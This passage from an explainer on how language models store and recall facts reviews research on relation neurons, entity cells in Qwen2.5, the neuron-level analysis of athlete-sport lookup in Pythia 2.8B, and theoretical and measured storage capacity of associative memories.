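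This does not settle what Dai's neurons do in BERT, where facts with different relations had almost no neurons in common, and it is weak evidence about MLPs in general. In the standard account of recall, the middle MLP layers add attributes at the end of the name, so the last layer is the least likely place to find stored facts. Balogh acknowledges that middle layers behave differently, but suggests that ROME changes routing rather than stored facts. Evidence from one layer of one small model cannot support that, particularly since ROME usually edits a much earlier layer.

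### Neurons for relations

Some neurons may respond to the relation rather than the subject. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for such neurons in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 models. For each of 12 relations, such as a company's chief executive or an athlete's sport, they ranked neurons by how well their average activity distinguished prompts about that relation from prompts about others. They then switched off the top 3,000 and asked the model about 50 facts with entirely different subjects.

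Switching off the selected neurons reduced accuracy for most relations, while switching off 3,000 random neurons made little difference. Because the subjects were new, the selected neurons must contribute something necessary for recalling many facts with the same relation. In the 7-billion-parameter model, 3,000 neurons are about 0.4% of the total. This total is larger than the usual count because it counts the outputs of all three MLP matrices separately, including the coordinates that each layer adds to the residual stream.

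Liu and colleagues describe three properties of these neurons.

The effect of switching off neurons is cumulative. The researchers took 103 prompts that the smaller model still answered correctly without the top 1,000 neurons but got wrong without the top 3,000. When they switched off only the 2,000 neurons ranked 1,001 to 3,000, just 25 of the 103 answers became wrong. So most of these facts did not depend on particular neurons among the 2,000, and the model failed only when it lost enough neurons in total. Liu and colleagues conclude in the published version that no single neuron fully encodes a fact.

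Several relations can also use the same neurons. Switching off the neurons for an athlete's sport made both models worse at naming an athlete's playing position, but not the other way round. In one of the less obvious cases, the neurons for a star's constellation affected answers about which continent a landmark is on. Neurons identified with English prompts also affected answers in several other languages.

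The third property is interference. In the smaller model, switching off the neurons for any of five other relations improved its answers about people's mothers. This might help repair mistakes, but the pattern differed between the two models.

The numbers depend on the method. *Rethinking Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the number of relevant neurons varies between relations, and that the results depend on which internal signal researchers use to identify them. It also finds that shared subjects do not fully explain the overlap between relations. Liu and colleagues also saw variation between relations. Switching off 50 neurons reduced accuracy for constellations from 80% to 50%, whereas the model still got about 20% of occupations right with 50,000 switched off.

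Relation neurons fit the additive account of recall, in which some components raise the scores of all sports regardless of the athlete. Disabling such a component would make the model fail to recall Michael Jordan's sport, even if the component contained no information about him. A neuron can therefore be necessary for recalling a fact without storing anything that distinguishes that fact from others.

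### Entity cells

*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case for neurons that represent individual entities. The title refers to the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds to one particular person. Yona and colleagues call their candidate neurons entity cells. Dai and colleagues had varied the wording of one fact, but Yona's team kept the entity the same and varied the attribute, with prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The location of Donald Trump". A neuron that responds equally to all of these is more likely to represent Trump than any one fact about him.

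They recorded every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. Some neurons are always more active than others, so they first ran 399 unrelated prompts to find each neuron's average activity μ and standard deviation σ. If a is the neuron's activity on a prompt about the entity, its standardised activity is

z = (a − μ) / (σ + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The stability score over several prompts about the same entity is

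S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z + ε)

The neuron with the highest score in the whole model becomes the entity's candidate cell. Suppose one neuron has z-values of 20 and 22 on two prompts. Its mean is 21 and its standard deviation is 1, so it scores 441. A neuron with values of 10 and 30 would have a similar mean but score only 40, because its values vary more.

The score is less reliable when there are few prompts, and Yona and colleagues used only two per entity. A neuron with values of 3.00 and 3.01 would score about 1,800 and rank above both of the others, although it is barely active. Among half a million neurons, some will have two values this close by coincidence. The score also doesn't take other entities into account, so it could in principle select the same neuron for every famous person.

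Yona and colleagues applied the method to 200 popular people, places, films and other entities in seven models. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, 99% of the top neurons were in layers 0 to 5, and nearly every entity had a different one. Barack Obama's was neuron 10,941 in layer 2. Coincidental matches would have been scattered over all the layers, so the results suggest that most of these were not coincidences.

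To test whether these neurons represent entities or just strings of text, the researchers repeated the search with other forms of a few names. They found one neuron for "Barack Obama" and most of its misspellings and rephrasings, another for "FBI" and its full form, and a third for "Paris" in several languages and scripts. This is some of the best evidence that a neuron can represent an entity, because a name's tokens in another script may have nothing in common with its English tokens.

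The full list of cells also contains evidence against that interpretation. Madrid shares a cell with the football club Atlético de Madrid, Japan with the Empire of Japan, and Troy with Helen of Troy. The names in each pair end in the same word, which suggests that some cells respond mainly to the end of a name. This cannot be true of every cell, because Mexico and New Mexico have different cells. But a cell that does not distinguish Helen of Troy from Troy is not a feature for either one.

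### Suppressing and injecting a cell

Yona and colleagues tested the cells in two ways. First, they multiplied a cell's activity by a number that they gradually lowered from 1 to −3. At −3, the model's recall of facts about Obama fell from 1 to 0.12, on a scale that compares it with recall for unfamiliar names, while recall of facts about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. For 131 of the 200 cells, this intervention reduced recall for the cell's own entity without otherwise disrupting the model.

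Yona and colleagues describe this as evidence that the cells are necessary, but multiplying a cell's activity by −3 does more than remove the cell. If the cell adds the vector av to the residual stream, removing it subtracts av, whereas multiplying by −3 subtracts 4av. Suppose the cell contributes 2 units in the direction for Obama and other neurons contribute 3. Removing the cell would leave 3 units, which might be enough to recall everything about him. Multiplying its activity by −3 changes its contribution to −6, which cancels the other neurons' contribution and brings the total to −3. The experiment shows that the cell can block recall of facts about Obama, but only setting its activity to zero would show whether recall depends on it.

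The second test was to activate an entity's cell when the text did not mention that entity. The researchers replaced the name in a question with a placeholder, as in "Who is the spouse of X?" They set the vector at X to an average over many entities, then activated Obama's cell there. They counted an answer as correct if its first token was among the model's five most likely next tokens.

They ran this test on the 131 cells that had passed the first one. Even with the real name in the question, the model met this standard on only 109 of 262 questions, so they report results for those 109. Activating the right cell gave a correct answer on 63.3% of them, compared with 1.8% for either the average vector alone or another entity's cell. Using more cells hardly helped, as 41 of 79 entities passed with one cell and 42 with several.

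The comparison with the wrong cell is convincing because it rules out that any strong disturbance would bring out the answer. Still, the researchers tried nine strengths for each entity, from 1 to 200 times the normal difference from the average, and reported the best, which they acknowledge makes the result optimistic. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because nine independent attempts with a 1.8% chance of success would succeed at least once about 15% of the time, far below 63.3%.

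Starting from the average vector also makes the task easier, because that vector already encodes that X is a well-known entity and the neuron only has to specify which one. The test therefore does not show that a single neuron can supply a complete representation of Obama on its own. It also counts only the first token, so it may overstate how much the model recalls.

### Other models and other entities

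The effects were much weaker outside Qwen2.5. The table shows how many of 200 entities had cells that passed the suppression test, and how many of those entities also passed a version of the injection test with up to five cells. An entity passed this version if injection restored at least 30% of the answer's normal probability and clearly beat the controls.

| Model | Passed suppression | Also passed injection |
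|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

Even in the best model, both tests worked for fewer than 40% of the entities, and in Llama and Mistral they both worked for only 2.5%. In the four models outside the Qwen family, the top neurons were also generally spread over more layers, and deeper ones. Other forms of a name led to the same neuron in only 30% to 50% of attempts. OLMo did fairly well on injection, but suppressing a neuron there also harmed recall for the comparison entity.

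The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B had the same top cell as the base model for 190 of the 200 entities. The cells therefore survive further training, but this is not an independent replication, because the tuned model started from the base model's weights. Qwen3-8B is a better test of whether the cells recur. Its cells were again mostly in early layers, but their causal effects were weaker than in Qwen2.5.

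Yona and colleagues suggest that differences in training data might explain why Qwen2.5 stands out, but they have not tested this. A model without entity cells could still have entity features. For example, the feature "is Michael Jordan" might be a direction spread over twenty neurons, and a method that ranks neurons one at a time would miss it.

The number of neurons also limits how many entities could have their own. Qwen2.5-7B has about 19,000 neurons per layer, or roughly 114,000 in layers 0 to 5, and those neurons are needed for other functions too. Less famous entities may well have to be represented by combinations of neurons. All 200 entities in the study were popular, so the results do not show how the model recalls the sport of an athlete whose name is rare in its training text.

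### Access and storage

Even a perfect entity cell may give access to facts about its entity without storing any of them. Suppose a neuron in layer 2 responds to "Michael Jordan" and writes a vector j that means only "this is Michael Jordan". MLPs in later layers then turn j into basketball, Chicago and American. Switching off the neuron would stop the model from recalling any of the three facts, although the weights that produce them from j would be intact. Activating the neuron at a placeholder would let the model recall all three.

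Alternatively, the neuron's value vector could be the sum of the directions for basketball, Chicago and American. The neuron would then store the facts itself, and later layers would only have to read them. Both versions predict the results of Yona and colleagues, who favour the first, in which the neurons give access to facts distributed elsewhere in the network. The neurons' early location fits that version. A researcher could test this by activating a neuron while disabling the MLP layers after it. The model should still recall many of the facts if the neuron stores them, but recall should fail if the neuron only gives access to them.

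An entity cell that gives access to facts differs from the recognition latents in Gemma, which respond to thousands of familiar names and cannot distinguish between them. It also differs from Dai's neurons, which act at the position of the answer, possibly only after the model has retrieved the fact.

An access point would explain half of the lookup. One neuron would perform the step from the tokens "Michael" and "Jordan" to the man, and a researcher could find and test that neuron, at least for some popular entities in one family of models. The step from the man to his sport could still be as unintelligible as the messy network's layer of 2,000 random keys, which would work just as well if it received a vector j for each athlete as input.

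## What happened when researchers tried to reverse-engineer one lookup?

The messy network is made up, and a trained model might store its athletes much more tidily. In *Fact Finding* (2023), Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to find out by taking one real lookup apart, neuron by neuron. They studied how the MLP layers of Pythia 2.8B, a 32-layer model, match an athlete's name to baseball, basketball or American football. After six or seven person-months, they knew where the lookup happens and had ruled out the simplest explanation of it, but they could not say how it works.

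### Cutting the circuit down

Each prompt gave the example that Tiger Woods plays golf, followed by an unfinished sentence such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The Google DeepMind team kept about 1,500 athletes from a larger Wikidata list, choosing those for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. They set this threshold to exclude lucky guesses. A model guessing at random among three sports for 1,000 unfamiliar athletes would be right about 333 times, and those athletes would look memorised. The team say that some of this bias probably remains.

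To find where the model reads the athlete's sport, the researchers took one attention head or MLP layer at a time and replaced its output with the output it produces for an athlete who plays a different sport. They changed only what that component sends directly to the prediction. A few components mattered, and the most important was head 20 in layer 16 (counting layers from 0), which reads from the end of the athlete's name. The next five most important heads got much of their signal from it.

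A head copies information linearly, so the researchers could build a linear probe without training it, by combining this head's weights with the unembedding vectors for the three sports. Such a probe is less likely to overfit than a trained one, and it reads directions that the model itself uses.

With this probe as a fixed readout, they removed as much of the rest of the model as they could:

| What remains | Accuracy |
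|---|---|
| The whole model | 100% |
| Everything up to layer 16, then the probe | 98% |
| Everything up to layer 6, then the probe | about 90% |
| The same, given only the name, with no attention from layer 2 onwards | 85% |
| The same, without the MLP in layer 1 | 81% |

The full model scores 100% because of how the team chose the athletes. The drop to 85% is small considering how much of the model is missing. The model retrieves the sport when it processes the name, whether or not the prompt is about sport. It needs attention only in layers 0 and 1, to combine the parts of the name, and removing attention from either layer was catastrophic.

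For athletes whose names are exactly two tokens, the circuit became simpler still. Pythia runs attention and MLPs in parallel, so the first MLP layer at "Jordan" receives only the embedding of "Jordan" and amounts to a second embedding table. When the team also fixed the attention patterns at their average values, the input to the next stage was just a sum:

x = u(Michael) + w(Jordan) + constant

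Here u and w are tables with one vector per token. This sum goes into the MLPs of layers 2 to 6, which have about 50,000 neurons in total, and the probe reads the sport at the end. On this filtered set of athletes, the five layers gave the right sport 86% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. The arrangement closely resembles the two imaginary networks, which also added a first-name vector to a surname vector and had to produce a sport. The difference is that this one came from a trained language model.

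### Why the lookup needs an AND

No linear readout of this sum can do the job properly. Any such readout gives each first name a score a and each surname a score b, and adds them. For Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, who both played basketball, that means

r(Michael Jordan) + r(Tim Duncan) = r(Michael Duncan) + r(Tim Jordan)

because both sides contain the same four scores. If the readout says "basketball" above a threshold θ, and both players are above it, the left side is more than 2θ. The right side is then more than 2θ too, so at least one of Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan must also be above the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1.5 and the scores are 1 for Michael, 1 for Jordan, 0.2 for Tim and 1.6 for Duncan. Michael Jordan gets 2 and Tim Duncan 1.8, as they should. Tim Jordan gets 1.2 and is safely excluded, but Michael Duncan gets 2.6, more than either real player.

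A single ReLU neuron that takes the raw sum as input has the same problem, since it is active exactly when a linear readout exceeds a threshold. The model needs something closer to a logical AND, which responds to "Michael" and "Jordan" together but not to either alone. The tidy network did this with one neuron per athlete, which takes a lot of neurons. Nanda and colleagues expect even Pythia 2.8B to have memorised more than 50,000 facts, and these five layers have only about 50,000 neurons, so athletes presumably have to share neurons.

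### Two hypotheses

The Google DeepMind team considered two ways the layers might do this. They stated both in a strong form so that each would give testable predictions, and they expected neither to be exactly right.

Single-step detokenisation is the simpler hypothesis. Detokenisation means turning the tokens of a name into a representation of whatever the name refers to. On this hypothesis, each neuron computes an AND for a small set of athletes and directly outputs all the facts the model has stored about them. A neuron for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would respond to (Michael OR Tim) AND (Jordan OR Duncan), so it would also wrongly respond to Tim Jordan.

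The mistakes do little harm if every athlete has a different set of neurons. Suppose one neuron covers Jordan and Duncan, another covers Jordan and Babe Ruth, and another covers Jordan and Joe Montana. The name "Michael Jordan" activates all three, so the output contains Jordan's facts three times and the other players' facts once each. "Tim Jordan" activates only one of them.

If this were how the model works, one layer would be enough, and the five layers would not use one another's results. The neurons that write the sport would compute the AND themselves. The same neurons would also matter equally for every fact about an athlete, because the same AND identifies him whichever fact the prompt is about.

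The hash-and-lookup hypothesis has two stages. In computing, a hash function turns an input into an output that looks random, so similar inputs don't get similar outputs. The early layers would do this to names, giving "Michael Jordan" a vector almost at right angles to the vector for every other name, including "Michael Duncan". Later layers would then look up the hashed vector.

Hashing removes the problem with the threshold. If the four hashed names are vectors of length 1 at right angles, a basketball neuron can use the sum of the vectors for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan as its key. The key's dot product is 1 with each of those two vectors and 0 with the vectors for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. A different neuron could detect players from Chicago in the same way, so separate neurons could store separate facts about one person.

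If the early layers did pure hashing, they would treat famous and invented names alike, and even random weights should hash names reasonably well. A probe could not detect an athlete's sport until the lookup began, when its accuracy would jump.

### Testing single-step detokenisation

To test whether the MLP layers depend on one another, the team took each pair of layers and replaced the earlier one's input to the later one with an average. They left unchanged what each layer sends to the heads that read the sport. Performance dropped significantly, especially when they cut the connections from layer 2, so later layers rely partly on the output of earlier ones.

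That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because cutting the connection could do damage even if layer 2 had added no information about the athlete. Layer 2 might change every name vector in some fixed way, for example by doubling the surname's part, and later layers might depend on that doubling.

The next experiment tested whether the same neurons matter for every fact about a person. The team found nine facts about Michael Jordan that the model could state correctly. At the token "Jordan", they went through the neurons in the five layers one at a time, replacing each neuron's activity with its average over all the athletes. Each time, they measured the change in the log probability of each correct answer. If the same neurons produced all nine facts, a neuron that mattered for one would matter for the others.

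The correlations between facts were very low, except for a moderate one between the year Jordan entered the NBA draft (1984) and the year he played at the Olympics (1992), perhaps because both answers are years. This is strong evidence against neurons that output everything about Jordan at once, though neurons that output some of his facts could still exist. However, the test covered only one athlete, and removing neurons one at a time can give misleading results if other neurons compensate.

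The most elaborate test asked which neurons compute the AND. For a neuron's activity h, the team defined its non-linear excess for Michael Jordan as

h(Michael Jordan) − h(other Jordans) − h(other Michaels) + h(neither)

where each term after the first is an average over names. If a neuron only adds something for Michael and something for Jordan, the excess is 0. A perfect AND gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, and a perfect OR gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

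A neuron can have a positive excess because it computes the AND or because an earlier neuron computed it and this one passes it on. To tell these apart, the team compared the excess before and after the neuron's non-linearity, which in Pythia is GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU. For example, if a ReLU neuron's inputs in the four cases are 1, 0, 0 and −1, the excess is 0 before the ReLU and 1 after it, so this neuron creates the AND. If the inputs are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the excess is 1 both before and after, so the AND was already present in its input.

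For each athlete, the researchers added up the excess that neurons create in this way, weighting each neuron by its direct effect on the head that reads the sport. They then divided this by the total excess in what the head reads. The median share was about 23%, but it should have been close to 100% if single-step detokenisation were right. For a typical athlete, most of the useful AND therefore reaches the head through neurons that use the output of earlier neurons.

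The researchers are wary of this experiment, which takes a difference of differences of differences and depends on many subjective choices about which neurons to count. They report that other choices gave similar results, and attempts to correct for one doubtful choice left the figure far from 100%. Each of the three tests could mislead for a different reason, so it would take an unlucky coincidence for all three to mislead in the same direction. The strong version of single-step detokenisation is therefore very probably false, at least for these athletes in this model.

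### Testing hash-and-lookup

The results also contradicted the pure form of the second hypothesis. Under pure hashing, the early layers would hold no information about sport, and then it would appear suddenly. The team trained probes for sport on the residual stream after each layer, using 80% of the names, and tested them on the other 20%. A probe on the summed name vectors was already right about 50% of the time, since some tokens occur in the name of only one famous athlete and some names are more common in certain sports. Accuracy then rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5.

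The MLP layers also treated known names differently from unknown ones. When the team paired up first names and surnames from their list, the outputs were larger for the real athletes than for the invented combinations. This was true even in layer 1, whose MLP is not part of the five-layer circuit. (It seems to affect whether the later heads look for a sport at all, but not which sport they find.)

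The best evidence for hashing comes from testing the equation that was a problem for linear readouts. If an MLP layer f preserved the linear structure of the names, the midpoint of f(Michael Jordan) and f(Tim Duncan) would equal the midpoint of f(Michael Duncan) and f(Tim Jordan). The researchers divided the distance between these midpoints by the distance they got using unrelated unknown names for the second pair. A ratio of 0 means the layer preserved the linear structure, and a ratio of 1 means "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan" have no more in common with the two players than arbitrary names do.

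Most of the MLP outputs scored between 0.6 and 0.7. When the team randomly shuffled the layers' weights, the score fell to between 0.2 and 0.4, so training has made these layers much better than random ones at separating a full name from its parts. The messy network, by contrast, had random keys. In the residual stream, which still contains the original sum, the score rose from about 0.3 after layer 2 to 0.5 after layer 6.

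But any mechanism that computes ANDs has to break linear structure, so we can't conclude from this result that hashing is the main purpose of the early layers. A partial version of the hypothesis survives, in which early layers mostly hash the name but also write some information about the sport, which later layers strengthen. The team think there may be some truth in this version but admit it is extremely hard to falsify. I would go further, because a mixture of hashing and lookup in unknown proportions fits almost any gradual improvement, so we learn little from it about what the neurons are doing.

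### The baseball neuron

Most of the computation was spread across many neurons, but a few individual neurons were interpretable. The clearest was neuron 6,045 in layer 5, which was generally more active on the names of baseball players. Given a random baseball player and a random athlete from another sport, the neuron was more active on the baseball player's name 89.3% of the time (an AUC of 0.893).

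The neuron, one of 50,000, also has a noticeable effect on the answer. It writes in a direction that the head in layer 16 turns into a higher score for "baseball" and a lower one for "football". Replacing its activity with the average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, and setting it to zero raised the loss to 0.559. Equivalently, the typical (geometric mean) probability of the right answer fell from about 85% to 75% in the first case and 57% in the second. The model usually still gets the sport right without the neuron.

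The neuron partly amplifies what earlier layers have already found. Its input and output vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.456, so it responds to some of the same information that it adds. To see whether it does anything else, the Google DeepMind team removed three directions from its input vector: the neuron's own output direction and two that the head uses for baseball. The AUC fell only from about 89% to 83%, so the neuron must also recognise baseball players by information in some other form.

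They hoped to show that this other information was specific to each player, as a true lookup would require. They took each athlete's vector and kept only the part at right angles to the vectors of all the other athletes, about 1,500 of them in a space of 2,560 dimensions. The neuron still separated baseball players from the rest with an AUC of about 60%, where chance is 50%. They then realised that this was not evidence of a lookup, because the same result would be expected without player-specific information. If every baseball player's vector is a shared "baseball" direction plus a lot of random noise, the other players' vectors do not capture the shared direction exactly, so some of it remains in the part they kept.

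Outside lists of athletes, the neuron responded to more than baseball. In news text, it responded to baseball and somewhat to other sports, such as cricket. On Wikipedia, it also responded to "External" in "External links" and to "goal" in "football goalkeeping". A reader of the Google DeepMind post suggested that the neuron may partly represent "not American football", which would explain the last example because the goalkeeping is in soccer. That would also fit the neuron's negative effect on "football", but it does not explain "External links".

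The neuron is good evidence for the attribute claim. It also supports the lookup claim a little, because it is an intermediate step that a person can recognise. But it represents a rough version of the answer and doesn't explain how the model links this particular combination of names to a baseball player.

### Multi-token embeddings

Nanda and colleagues recommended that future work focus on what this step produces, and thought it fine to treat the step itself as a black box. They were unsure whether anyone should keep trying to explain the mechanism, but said they would be excited to see progress on it. They proposed thinking of the early layers as producing a multi-token embedding. An ordinary embedding table stores a vector for each token, so there is no calculation to explain. Similarly, the early layers would give "Michael Jordan" a vector from which later layers can read his sport,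 his team and other facts. The structure of that vector is worth studying even if the process that produces it has none.

For this to work, the early layers have to depend mainly on the last few tokens. To test this, the team compared a token's residual stream in its full text with its residual stream when they kept only a few of the preceding tokens. The two were more similar in early layers than in later ones, and the similarity declined gradually over the first ten layers. Even in layer 0, though, the cosine similarity was often below 0.95, and particularly low for punctuation and words such as "and". Early layers therefore specialise in nearby text but are not limited to it.

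The researchers give a practical reason for leaving the mechanism as a black box. They expect the computation that matters most for understanding a model's behaviour to happen in middle and late layers, which use the retrieved attributes and do not depend on how the model retrieved them. They also argue that pure memorisation gives little reason to expect meaningful steps in between. But they acknowledge that without understanding how a layer adds facts, it is hard to be sure of having found all the facts it adds.

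The team did not use sparse autoencoders, which were just becoming popular when they finished. They guessed that a very wide one might find an "is Michael Jordan" latent, but doubted that this would explain the lookup. If such a feature is spread over many neurons, each with its own non-linearity, working out how the layer computes it still means understanding all of those neurons together.

It is unclear how far the conclusion extends. The team studied 1,500 facts in layers with about 50,000 neurons, so many different accounts of the neurons could fit the data equally well. They looked only at facts about athletes, which they chose because they expected no useful patterns in them. A neuron that looks meaningless on these facts might have an obvious role in facts about cities or chemical elements. They also tested only two detailed hypotheses, which they describe as fairly idiosyncratic.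 Their failure to find structure is some evidence that there is none, but they say they cannot confidently rule it out.

A reader proposed a possible way around the shortage of data, which was to change one athlete's sport, retrain the five layers with as little disturbance as possible, and see which weights moved. Nanda replied that this has the same problem as editing with ROME, because the retrained layers might override the old fact instead of changing it.

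About a year after the study came out, Nanda reviewed it and called the results fairly negative. He noted his bias but still considered it one of the studies of factual recall he trusted most. He also thought it had taken too long and that few people had built on it. He had come to see this kind of neuron-level work as "cursed" and recommended other approaches, such as transcoders. As the messy network showed, a transcoder could reproduce the table without explaining how the neurons store it, so switching to transcoders changes the goal as well as the method.

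### Why did a later study find entity cells?

In 2026, Yona and colleagues found single neurons, mostly in early layers, that can control recall of many facts about one entity. These neurons look like what the Google DeepMind team had failed to find, but the two results are less contradictory than they seem.

For one thing, they come from different models. The cells were much clearer in Qwen2.5-7B than in any model from another family, and Pythia was not among the seven models tested. If Llama and Mistral have few convincing cells, Pythia may well have few too.

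The entities also differ, as Yona's list of 200 has no well-known baseball, basketball or American football player, and its "Jordan" is the country. Many of the names are single words, such as "Paris" and "Japan", which a model can often identify from one token without computing an AND. The most relevant entries are people whose first name and surname are both common, such as Michael Jackson and Will Smith. Each has a cell that passed the suppression test (in layers 2 and 3), so some cells may well combine the parts of a name. Calculating the non-linear excess of Will Smith's cell, comparing it with names like "Adam Smith", would show whether that neuron computes the AND or receives it from an earlier one.

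The studies also set different standards. Yona's team tested whether changing one neuron could block or cause recall, and allowed strong interventions such as multiplying its activity by −3. The Google DeepMind team wanted to explain everything the five layers do to produce a sport. Finding an entity cell for Michael Jordan would not meet that standard if the cell only identified him and later neurons retrieved his sport.

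One Google DeepMind result conflicts with the idea of a dominant entity cell, at least for Jordan in Pythia. If recall of all nine facts had depended heavily on one neuron in layers 2 to 6, replacing its activity with the average would have hurt all nine answers, and the correlations between facts would have been high. This test would have missed a cell in layer 1, or one whose loss other neurons could compensate for.

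An entity feature spread over many neurons would also fit the low correlations. Suppose twenty neurons each write part of a vector that represents Michael Jordan. His sport might depend mostly on some parts of the vector and his draft year on others, so no neuron would matter equally for both. The whole vector would still identify him, and the layers would have to build on one another, as the Google DeepMind team found.

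This suggests a way to reconcile the studies. Both models may use an early step that gives each entity a distinctive vector and a later step that looks up its attributes. In Qwen2.5, one neuron sometimes does much of the early step for a very famous entity. In Pythia, and perhaps for less famous entities in any model, that step may be spread over many neurons. Researchers could check this by running Yona's search on the 1,500 athletes in Pythia, and the nine-fact test on entities with cells in Qwen2.5, including athletes whose names are rare in the training text.

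## What do small networks with known facts show about storage?

Pythia was difficult to study partly because the layers examined also store an unknown number of other facts. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing a list of facts and training a small network on nothing else, or by setting the weights by hand. They then know exactly what the network has to store, so they can measure how many facts fit and see whether the network stores them in any orderly way.

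### A matrix as a memory

A single matrix can already store facts. Give each subject i a key vector e_i and each possible answer a value vector u, and write f(i) for the answer that belongs to subject i. The matrix

W = Σ_i u_f(i) e_iᵀ

is called a linear associative memory. (ROME treats an MLP's output matrix as one.) If all keys have length 1, multiplying W by the key of subject j gives

W e_j = u_f(j) + Σ_{i≠j} u_f(i) (e_i · e_j)

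The first term is the right answer. The sum is interference from the other facts, each weighted by how similar its key is to e_j. We read out an answer by taking the dot product of W e_j with every value vector and choosing the vector with the highest score.

If the keys are all at right angles to each other, there is no interference, but d dimensions have room for only d such keys. Otherwise, recall depends on which facts have overlapping keys. Suppose four athletes have two-dimensional keys, and the value vectors for basketball and baseball have length 1 and are at right angles. The table shows the scores for basketball and baseball, in that order, when the matrix stores athletes A to C and when it stores all four.

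| Athlete | Key | Sport | Scores, three facts | Scores, four facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | basketball | 1.6, 0 | 1.6, 0.8 |
| B | (0.6, 0.8) | basketball | 1.6, 0.8 | 1.6, 1.76 |
| C | (0, 1) | baseball | 0.8, 1 | 0.8, 1.6 |
| D | (0.8, 0.6) | baseball | – | 1.76, 1.6 |

The matrix recalls the first three facts correctly. Adding D causes errors on both D and B, whose keys are nearly the same. No matrix could recall all four facts, because D's key equals 0.35 times A's plus 0.75 times B's, so any matrix that scores basketball above baseball for A and B must do the same for D. A linear readout of athletes' names fails for a similar reason.

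### Why width and a non-linearity help

The keys of B and D have a dot product of 0.96, so each fact interferes with the other almost at full strength. Raising every dot product to the seventh power would reduce 0.96 to 0.75, 0.8 to 0.21 and 0.6 to 0.03, while leaving 1 unchanged. B would then score 1.03 for basketball and 0.96 for baseball, and D would score 1.03 for baseball and 0.96 for basketball, so the memory would recall all four facts.

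An MLP can approximate such a memory. In the construction that Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, sketch, every neuron reads its input with a random vector. The vector it writes is a sum of the answers to all the facts, each weighted by a polynomial of the neuron's response to that subject's key. With enough neurons, the random errors average out and the layer computes roughly

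Σ_i u_f(i) (e_i · e_j)^k

for some power k. (The full proof uses a more complicated variant.) This is close to the messy network from the first section, which also had random keys.

The capacity of these memories depends on how much random vectors overlap. In d dimensions, two random vectors of length 1 have a dot product of about 1/√d, positive or negative. If every subject has a different answer, each fact stored in the linear memory changes the score of a typical wrong answer by about 1/√d × 1/√d = 1/d. Because the signs are random, the changes from N facts add up to about √N/d, which stays well below the right answer's score of 1 as long as N is much smaller than d². A matrix with d² entries can therefore store roughly d² facts.

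Nichani and colleagues prove this up to logarithmic factors, and also that an MLP with m neurons can store about md facts. In both cases, the number of facts grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Memories they trained by gradient descent showed the same scaling. They also prove that a one-layer transformer can store its facts in either the attention weights or the MLP.

Athletes' sports are harder to store because thousands of athletes share the same answer. All the basketball players add to the same score, so the second factor of 1/√d disappears and the capacity of a linear memory can fall to about d. For a transformer layer with an MLP, the guarantee holds only if the MLP has at least about as many neurons as there are facts with the most common answer.

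Such proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (Vural, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) analysed a simplified training procedure with three gradient steps, in which the model also has to find the relevant token among distractors. Training reached nearly optimal capacity with short sequences, but needed more parameters or more examples with long ones.

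*Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory that resembles the tidy network. All embeddings are at right angles to each other, and there are three neurons for each pair of subject and answer. One of the three responds to the subject together with the relation and writes the answer. Anyone could read the facts from these weights, but 1,000 subjects and 1,000 answers would require 3 million neurons, many of them for pairs that no fact connects.

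### How many bits fit in a parameter?

The proofs leave open how many facts each parameter can hold in practice. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured this by training language models on biographies of up to 20 million invented people. Each person had a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, plus a work city determined by the employer. Specifying one of 300 universities takes log₂ 300 ≈ 8.2 bits, and specifying all of a person's random details takes about 48 bits. Because the details are random, a model can only get them right by storing them. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore used the models' accuracy to calculate a lower bound on the number of bits stored.

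GPT-2-style models of many sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits per parameter if each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit if it appeared 100 times. With 1,000 appearances, even models without any MLP layers came close to 2 bits, so facts don't have to be stored in MLPs. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. When junk made up seven-eighths of the training tokens and each useful fact appeared 100 times, models stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk.

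This makes it unlikely that a model gives every athlete a neuron. A neuron in Pythia 2.8B has 2,560 input weights and 2,560 output weights. At 2 bits per weight, it can store about 10,000 bits, or the random details of roughly 200 of the people in Allen-Zhu and Li's data. A neuron used for only one person would leave nearly all of this capacity unused. A model could still give neurons to a few very famous people, so the argument doesn't count against the entity cells in Qwen2.5.

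Capacity is higher for plain strings. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained GPT-style models with up to 6.9 million parameters on sequences of random tokens. They measured

stored information = H(X) − H(X | θ)

where H(X) is the number of bits needed to describe the training data X, and H(X | θ) is the number still needed by someone who has the trained model θ. As they increased the amount of data, the stored information rose and then levelled off. The plateau was at 3.51 bits per parameter on average for models trained with 16-bit numbers, and 3.83 for 32-bit numbers.

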